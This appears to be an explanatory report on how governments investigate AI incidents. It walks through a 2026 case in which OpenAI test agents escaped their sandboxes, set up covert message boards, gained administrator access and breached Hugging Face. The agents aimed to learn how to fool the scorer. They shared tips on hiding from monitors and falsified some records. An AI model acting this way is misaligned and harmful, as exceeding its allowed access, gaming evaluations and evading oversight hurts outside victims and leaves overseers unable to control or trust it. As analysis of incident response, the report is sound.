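# Government investigations of incidents at AI companies: what triggers them, how they work and what they find

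## What is a government investigation of an AI incident?

A government investigation of an AI incident is an official inquiry into an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its developer had set. Developers here are companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and are often called "AI labs". Legislators, regulators and prosecutors can all open such inquiries, as can accident boards, which are public bodies that study crashes and similar disasters. Their powers vary widely. A single US senator can usually only ask a company for information, whereas the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can fine a company for not answering.

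Government investigations of AI incidents became a pressing subject in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) got out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents breached a company that hosts AI models. By October, a senator had questioned OpenAI, and the Commission had questioned both developers. Headlines called both inquiries a "probe", but companies are legally required to respond only to the Commission.

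### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025 and adopted a working one that covers both events that did harm and events that could have. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*. It counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it leads to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Wei and Heim instead use "hazard" for a flaw in a system that has not yet met the conditions in which it could do damage.

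The wide sense of "incident" is more useful here because a call for an investigation can follow actual harm, a near miss or a broken rule. In one of Wei and Heim's examples, an AI system caused actual harm by accidentally deleting all of a company's code. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent orders a payment to a fraudster and a bank clerk stops it. A rule violation need not involve any harm. For example, an agent that reaches the open internet from a test meant to keep it offline has gone outside its developer's limits, even if it does nothing once it gets there.

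One event can fall under several of these headings. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents exceeded their limits and also harmed an outside company. An agent can break its developer's rules without anyone having broken the law. A developer can also break the law when its models have done nothing wrong, for instance by missing a reporting deadline.

Statutes use narrower terms than any of these, and those terms determine what a company must report to the government. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, is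 narrower still. The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four categories of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

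If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, injured nobody and did modest damage, most people would call that an incident, but the developer would have to report it to California only if the deception category applied. This gap is one reason officials often begin by asking questions rather than by reading a filed report.

### The ladder of official responses

Official responses range in severity from a public statement, through a letter of inquiry, a hearing, a voluntary request for information, a compulsory demand and a formal proceeding, to a lawsuit or prosecution. They differ mostly in what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.

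Any official can make a public statement. It may affect a company's share price or embarrass its chief executive, but it contains no request that the company could refuse.

A letter of inquiry is a set of written questions from a legislator to a company. Any member of Congress can send one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's research staff, members may investigate on their own initiative but generally can't compel anyone to cooperate without the backing of their chamber or a committee. The company may lawfully leave the letter unanswered. A false answer is riskier than no answer, because the federal crime of making false statements covers investigations under the authority of a committee or subcommittee.

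Committees hold hearings. A witness who is only invited can decline, though refusing brings some bad publicity, and the committee must then decide whether to issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A hearing is not a trial, even when witnesses testify under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service, a witness may invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination but has no right to present evidence or cross-examine other witnesses.

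A voluntary request for information can look much like a letter of inquiry, but it comes from a body that could demand the same material. Congressional committees generally start this way because it is quicker, and many recipients comply at least in part. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, also uses voluntary requests. In the EU, the nearest equivalent is a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Refusing a voluntary request carries no penalty in itself, but it gives the body a reason to compel the recipient to respond.

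With a compulsory demand, refusal starts to have legal consequences, and these vary by sender:

- A congressional committee issues a subpoena. If the recipient defies it, the committee's chamber can refer the matter to the Department of Justice for prosecution, with a possible sentence of up to a year in prison, or a court can order compliance. A conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the information; a court order is the better route to the documents. The Senate used both methods in 2024 against the head of the hospital company Steward Health Care, a case that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025).
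- The FTC issues subpoenas and civil investigative demands. The latter can require written answers to questions as well as documents and testimony. In a guide to its own powers, the FTC (2025) explains that it must ask a federal court to enforce either one, and that a company that then disobeys the court faces penalties for contempt. The FTC can also order a company to file a special report, under section 6(b) of its founding statute. After a notice of default and a 30-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for each further day of silence.
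- The European Commission sends a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Despite its mild name this is a compulsory demand. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the act's rules on fines, puts the ceiling at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failing to comply with a request exposes a company to that fine, as does supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, provided the Commission finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission does not need a court order first.

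A formal proceeding begins when an agency moves from gathering facts to making a case. The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company may settle or contest the charges before an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within the agency. In the EU, the separate formal step is to open proceedings that may lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then gives the company at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and allows the Commission to disregard anything that arrives late. A company that refuses to take part at this stage mainly loses its chance to reply.

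Lawsuits and prosecutions are the last step. The FTC can ask a federal court to stop a practice, state attorneys general can sue under state law, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. California's attorney general, for example, enforces the civil penalty in SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. A company that ignores a civil suit risks losing by default, and one that defies the resulting order risks contempt of court. The European Commission can impose its fines without suing, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

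Officials do not have to go through these stages in order. The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is a prima facie case of infringement. A legislator who cannot compel a company to cooperate can ask an agency with that power to investigate. The FTC's *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), part of the agency's rules, lists requests from Congress or the president and complaints from the public among the ways an FTC investigation may begin.

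### How to tell which "probe" is meant

The word "investigation" can refer to anything from a letter of inquiry to a formal proceeding, as two stories from late 2026 show. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported on a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley wrote of "my investigation" and asked for internal communications and technical details by October 1. Senate rules give subcommittees subpoena power, but Hawley had sent a letter of inquiry. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on December 6 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both developers. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The "probes"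 in the headline were formal proceedings that had not begun, though the requests already carried the threat of a fine.

The document itself usually shows what kind of inquiry it belongs to, through its operative verb, the legal provision it cites and the consequence it states. A letter of inquiry is worded as a request. The sample subpoena in the Congressional Research Service's manual states that "you are required to produce all responsive documents" and forbids the destruction of any record it covers. An FTC demand rests on a resolution in which the commissioners authorize compulsion, and a demand for documents must describe each class of material, set a return date and name the official who will receive the material. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, an EU request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong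 or misleading answer. A document that refers to preliminary findings belongs to a formal proceeding.

A company that receives a compulsory demand is not necessarily a suspect. The FTC sometimes sends civil investigative demands to businesses that only hold relevant information, according to the National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections*. FTC investigations are also generally confidential until the agency files a complaint, so there may be no public document, and a lack of news about an investigation is weak evidence that none exists.

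### Safety investigations and enforcement investigations

Investigations also differ in purpose, whatever their place on the ladder. A safety investigation examines why an accident happened in order to prevent the next one, not to assign blame. An enforcement investigation examines whether someone broke the law, and it can end in a lawsuit, a fine or a settlement. Both may start from the same event, and investigators may need the same computer logs for each. Suppose an agent escapes from a test because two engineers each thought the other had closed a network connection. A safety investigator would want to know how the misunderstanding arose and whether other companies run tests the same way. An enforcement lawyer would care about the misunderstanding only so far as it bears on a legal duty.

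Enforcement agencies and safety investigators need different levels of proof. The FTC can file a complaint when it has "reason to believe" a company broke the law, but must then prove the violation if the company contests it. The European Commission must find intent or negligence before it can fine a company. A safety investigator has no charge to prove, so it can publish a probable cause, or several contributing causes, on evidence that would not support a penalty. Enforcement can also end without the facts being tested, because a company may sign an FTC consent agreement without admitting liability.

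Safety investigators also tend to publish their findings, since other companies can make little use of them otherwise. Enforcement agencies keep their files closed while they build a case, partly to protect trade secrets, and eventually release only what the case required.

The biggest practical difference between investigating to learn and investigating to hold someone accountable is how freely people talk. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and concluded that a single system can in theory serve both goals but rarely does in practice. They argue that a voluntary scheme in which companies report to their own regulator would fail if the prospect of fines deterred them from reporting, and they suggest building a separate system for each goal. Their argument is about reporting systems, not investigations, and it rests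 on case studies rather than a measurement of how much the fear of fines reduces reporting. But the incentive is much the same in an investigation. Enforcement agencies can force companies to hand over evidence, but this works best when investigators already know what to ask for. A company that expects a fine has little reason to mention a log or a failed test that nobody has asked about.

Few of the bodies that might investigate an AI developer fit either type perfectly. Congress cannot fine anyone for breaking a law, and its investigations must serve a legislative purpose, so their aim is closer to that of safety work, though a televised hearing can feel like a prosecution to the witness. The FTC mainly enforces the law, but it can use its section 6(b) orders for broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose.

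| Body | Kind of investigation | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Neither, strictly: fact-finding for legislation | Hearings, a report, a bill |
| US federal agencies, such as the FTC | Mostly enforcement; some general studies | A settlement, an order, a lawsuit |
| State attorneys general | Enforcement | A settlement, a lawsuit, civil penalties |
| EU AI Office, within the European Commission | Enforcement | Binding commitments, restrictions on a model, a fine |
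| Accident boards | Safety | A public report on causes, with recommendations |

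## What happened in the 2026 incidents behind the current calls?

The companies involved investigated the Hugging Face incident before any government did. OpenAI and Hugging Face each searched their own systems, and OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to examine part of what had happened. The breach is well established, because Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records before OpenAI found matching traces in its research network. What is known about events inside OpenAI depends mostly on the company's own account. It is now up to the California courts to decide whether anyone broke the law.

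### The test and the missed warnings

The incident took place during tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. In its technical report on the incident, published on August 26, 2026, OpenAI explained that it turns off some safeguards in such tests to measure a model's full capabilities. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", a computing environment without direct internet access. But all the agents could download software packages from a shared internal server that could reach the internet.

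Two months before the breach, during training runs in May, agents that could not get the files they needed started leaving notes for one another on the package server, and other agents replied. By May 26 some agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden access at around that time. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

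The agents' heavy traffic caused the server to fail on July 4. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took it offline, found signs of an administrator-level compromise and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, but by its own timeline, other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. There is little reason to doubt this admission, since it hurts OpenAI. But the admission doesn't explain why the information failed to reach the people who needed it, and OpenAI said its review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way.

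### The breach

On July 8 the agents found a new way to leave messages and to reach the internet. According to the outside researchers' account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the board started with one agent's request for help on an impossible task. Impossible tasks were common. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report, that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board.

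The most widely quoted figures come from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported Painter's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. Painter testified that:

- OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents;
- roughly 1,200 of them joined the shared message board;
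- they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there;
- about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, give the same figures except for the number of agents launched, which they put at "tens of thousands" across several models. This is the least precise of the four figures, because the other three come from the researchers' own analysis of the board and the agents' transcripts.

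On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get deeper into those systems. By OpenAI's account they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions between July 9 and July 13 in its forensic analysis, The Decoder reported.

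No human told the agents to do this. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the rest, according to Wijk and colleagues. Once the attack began, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. Their reasoning, written as they worked, shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment but went ahead because it might help the group cheat.

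The incident also affected outside companies other than Hugging Face. In late July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers' assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agent did not compromise Modal's own platform. In updates to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

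After July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to a cluster of research machines. OpenAI reports that no customer data was affected, but outsiders have had no way to check this.

### How the companies connected the two events

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the company's statement described an automated attacker running on an unknown language model. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognized its part in the attack.

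OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research network. On July 20, OpenAI staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

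The parties give different accounts of how the activity was discovered. In July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, asserts that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report supports a mixed account, in which its own alert came first and Hugging Face's reply helped show what the alert meant. The alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's network, not their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, Hugging Face might well have been the one to make the connection.

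### What OpenAI's own investigation covered

OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation. The technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts hired to help OpenAI's outside lawyers. This arrangement is common after a breach, and it can make the experts' working papers harder for a regulator or an opponent in court to obtain.

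OpenAI published its findings in stages and corrected some of them as it went. On July 21 it described the research model as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a prototype it had never planned to release. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI researchers revealed that the agents had earlier attacked the company's own systems (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The full technical report followed three weeks later.

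OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a combination of four patterns. The agents had a habit of "reward hacking", or earning a good score in ways the developer did not intend. They rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. They found unauthorized ways to talk to one another, and they took on goals that other agents passed to them. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. This evidence is useful, but only OpenAI holds the data behind it.

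Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page technical report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's own post-mortem, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI presented its report as a set of technical lessons and treated its staff's response as a separate matter. A safety investigator would probably have started with the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

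### What the outside team could see

OpenAI announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, would assess how the models had behaved. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. Wijk and colleagues disclose that the team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

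OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement left out the activity in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The team did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

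OpenAI gave the team about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included each agent's raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack.

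The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request what they wanted. They could not question the research model either, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

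OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the team's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work. It withheld some figures and some context on how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. For the same reason, it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that, beyond the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this.

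The researchers called their answers "preliminary". They knew that some agents had communicated through channels missing from their data, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. A bigger problem was that there was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

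METR's independence was also in question, because it depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Critics raised the same problem. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quoted David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said such groups have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. His criticism about time is fair, but most of the relevant records survived, and OpenAI handed over more of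 them when asked. The review was limited more by its narrow scope than by missing data.

Even so, the review changed the public account of why the attack happened. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The outside team found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

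### The wider activity

The review did not examine whether the July breach was an isolated event, but within ten days of the review's publication, a report of other agent activity made clear that it was not. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup.

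OpenAI acknowledged the episode only after Reuters reported it. Raphael Satter of Reuters wrote that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to Nolan, unnamed employees alleged that executives had pressed them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. The company also argued that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such misbehavior. In late July it had said publicly that it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That may have been true, since the agents on the wiki did not break into anything, but it gave readers no hint that a second group of agents had escaped notice for weeks.

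Other researchers then looked for more cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described agents that collected access keys exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was of a kind meant for the public, and the researchers stressed that nobody had hacked a private FBI database. The Express Tribune (2026), drawing on Reuters, cited one researcher's count of 18 sites and described the activity as closer to spam than to hacking. These counts deserve some caution because, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), most of the finds amounted to a handful of posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

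Better-documented cases came from OpenAI itself, often under pressure from the press. The company disclosed six further incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A week later, *The New York Times* described four attempts by OpenAI's agents in May and June to get into university and government data systems, and OpenAI confirmed them (summarized in Hensley, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*). Three of the attempts apparently failed. The fourth, on June 18, reached non-public files in an Australian service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Officials found no evidence that the agents had seen personal records.

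Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, the agents in these four cases were doing ordinary data gathering rather than a hacking test, and they looked for another way in after a website blocked them. A company can attribute the July breach partly to the hacking test and the safeguards it had turned off, but a hacking test can't explain what happened in Australia.

The disclosures continued into the autumn. OpenAI's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing" review of how its agents had used the internet (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened.

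Some larger claims remain allegations. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Liu reported that a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer-access law. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. In response to the state's suit, OpenAI said California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

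Anthropic disclosed that it had found the problem in its own family of AI models, Claude, which had reached the systems of three outside organizations during tests. Like OpenAI's early statements, this was the developer's own account.

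## What turns an AI incident into a call for investigation?

Calls for an official investigation of an AI incident almost always follow a publication, which may be the company's own disclosure, an announcement by a victim outside the company, or a press report that contradicts or adds to what the company has said. Other triggers include redactions, limits on outside review, whistleblowers, formal complaints from campaign groups, and deaths, especially of children. Most of these triggers played some part in the Hugging Face incident.

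### From disclosure to lawsuit

The table counts days from July 21, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. It covers the main official steps in the United States and the disclosures between them.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | −5 | Hugging Face announces a break-in, apparently by an AI agent |
| July 21 | 0 | OpenAI says the agents were its own |
| July 24 | 3 | Reuters reports that OpenAI did not notice for a week |
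| July 28 | 7 | OpenAI and *Wired* report that the agents got into other accounts |
| July 31 | 10 | Leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| August 3 | 13 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August 10 | 20 | Twenty-nine House Democrats write to OpenAI and call for hearings |
| August 20 | 30 | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| August 26 | 36 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |
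| September 2 | 43 | Representative Greg Casar tells OpenAI its answers are insufficient |
| September 3 | 44 | *The New York Times* reports on limits to the outside review |
| By September 6 | 47 | News of a California investigation is public |
| September 9 | 50 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal write to OpenAI |
| September 30 | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing; California serves a subpoena at about this time |
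| November 16 | 118 | California sues |

The first letter from Congress took ten days, and the first subpoena in the table came six days before OpenAI's technical report, but the Senate letters took seven weeks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, could have written in July if the breach alone had been enough to prompt them, but they wrote two weeks after OpenAI's report and six days after the *Times* story. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Hawley launched the inquiry in response to findings in OpenAI's report. Blumenthal's office presented his letter as a response to the *Times* in a press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026).

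The third trigger came that week, on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of recklessness. Kapko reported that Hawley used warnings from Anthropic researchers in the letter. With three triggers in two weeks, it's hard to say how much each contributed.

### The company, the victim and the press

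Hugging Face's July 16 announcement described a break-in by an autonomous agent, but the letters in the table all came after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Until then, officials had no AI developer to question. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI, which Hugging Face had contacted, declined to comment in the first days after the admission, while others called for more transparency.

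An outside victim still makes a difference, because officials can compare the victim's account with the company's. In their joint letter, the attorneys general of the 15 states stressed that Hugging Face had found the attack first (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The House Democrats asked OpenAI in their letter which company had found the breach first (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The agents' activity on OpenAI's own servers in May had no outside victim to report it, so nobody outside the company could have raised that question.

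Much of what the early letters added to OpenAI's statements came from press reports. The six footnotes in the briefing request released by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cite only OpenAI's announcement and articles in *Wired*, Reuters and *Business Insider*. Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chair, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, were worried that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. The attorneys general took their most alarming details from Reuters, which reported that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

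Officials seem to react more strongly when a company contradicts itself than when it reports bad news. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird complained in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been vague in public. By then, OpenAI had updated its first statement to add more affected accounts. An honest company would publish such a correction as it learned more, but readers can see it as an admission that the first version hid something.

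Letters that rely on early accounts also repeat their mistakes. The attorneys general wrote that the agents had broken in to steal an answer key. That was OpenAI's explanation at the time, but the outside researchers later revised it. In September Blumenthal (2026) wrote, citing the *Times*, that the outside team had received data on only one week. Casar (2026) had given the correct period a week earlier. These errors do little harm in a letter of inquiry, which is meant to get better information, but they would matter more in a lawsuit.

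A press report can also prompt an inquiry when the company has disclosed nothing. On July 28 *Wired* published an investigation of AI tools on Hugging Face that make fake nude images of real people. Two days later the Joint Economic Committee (2026), which has members from both chambers of Congress, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive with questions about it. The letter cited researchers who had examined nearly 500 apps on the site and found signs that 3% of them screened their output. It was sent a day before the first letter in the table, which was to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face.

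### Limits on outside review

OpenAI invited in outside researchers, but the limits it set on them became a reason for more scrutiny. Casar called the researchers "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access" and objected to the narrow scope of their work. Hawley complained about redactions in OpenAI's report. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the researchers anything they requested.

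These complaints are reasonable, since only someone with legal powers can get past a limit that a company has set. But they can expose a company that allows outside review to closer questioning than one that refuses it. A developer that allows no review has no terms of access to defend and publishes no report with visible redactions. Legislators knew what the outside team had missed because the team had listed it. They could have criticized a company for refusing any review, but they would have had far fewer specific questions to ask.

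### Whistleblowers and other insiders

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers at OpenAI had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities certain things. The complaint concerned contracts that could stop officials from hearing of an AI incident, not an incident itself. It gave the SEC a claim under an existing rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible violations of securities law. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what came of the request.

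Coxon resigned and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, but alleged no specific violation and disclosed no hidden incident. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story, described lawmakers as apparently responding to both these concerns and the breach. On the day Hawley's inquiry became public, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. A resignation like this gives investigators little to follow up, but it can make an investigation easier to justify.

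Anonymous insiders probably had more influence on the content of the letters. Reuters had spoken to four people familiar with how OpenAI trains its models. In his first question, Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

Some officials have tried to protect such people, with mixed results. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing. Alabama, one of the 15, then demanded that the company identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The list might help investigators find good witnesses, but the company would have to compile a record of its internal critics, and employees who knew that might hesitate to put concerns in writing.

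### Complaints from campaign groups

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the FTC on March 30, 2023. It asked the agency to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The complaint described GPT-4 as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. No single accident prompted the complaint, and much of its evidence came from a document on GPT-4's known risks that OpenAI had published with the model.

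*The Washington Post* reported in July 2023, three and a half months later, that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The timing suggests that the complaint helped, but the FTC had other reasons to investigate, including a software bug that had exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details and chat titles that March. Unlike an open letter, a formal complaint goes to an agency with the power to act and sets out which law the company may have broken.

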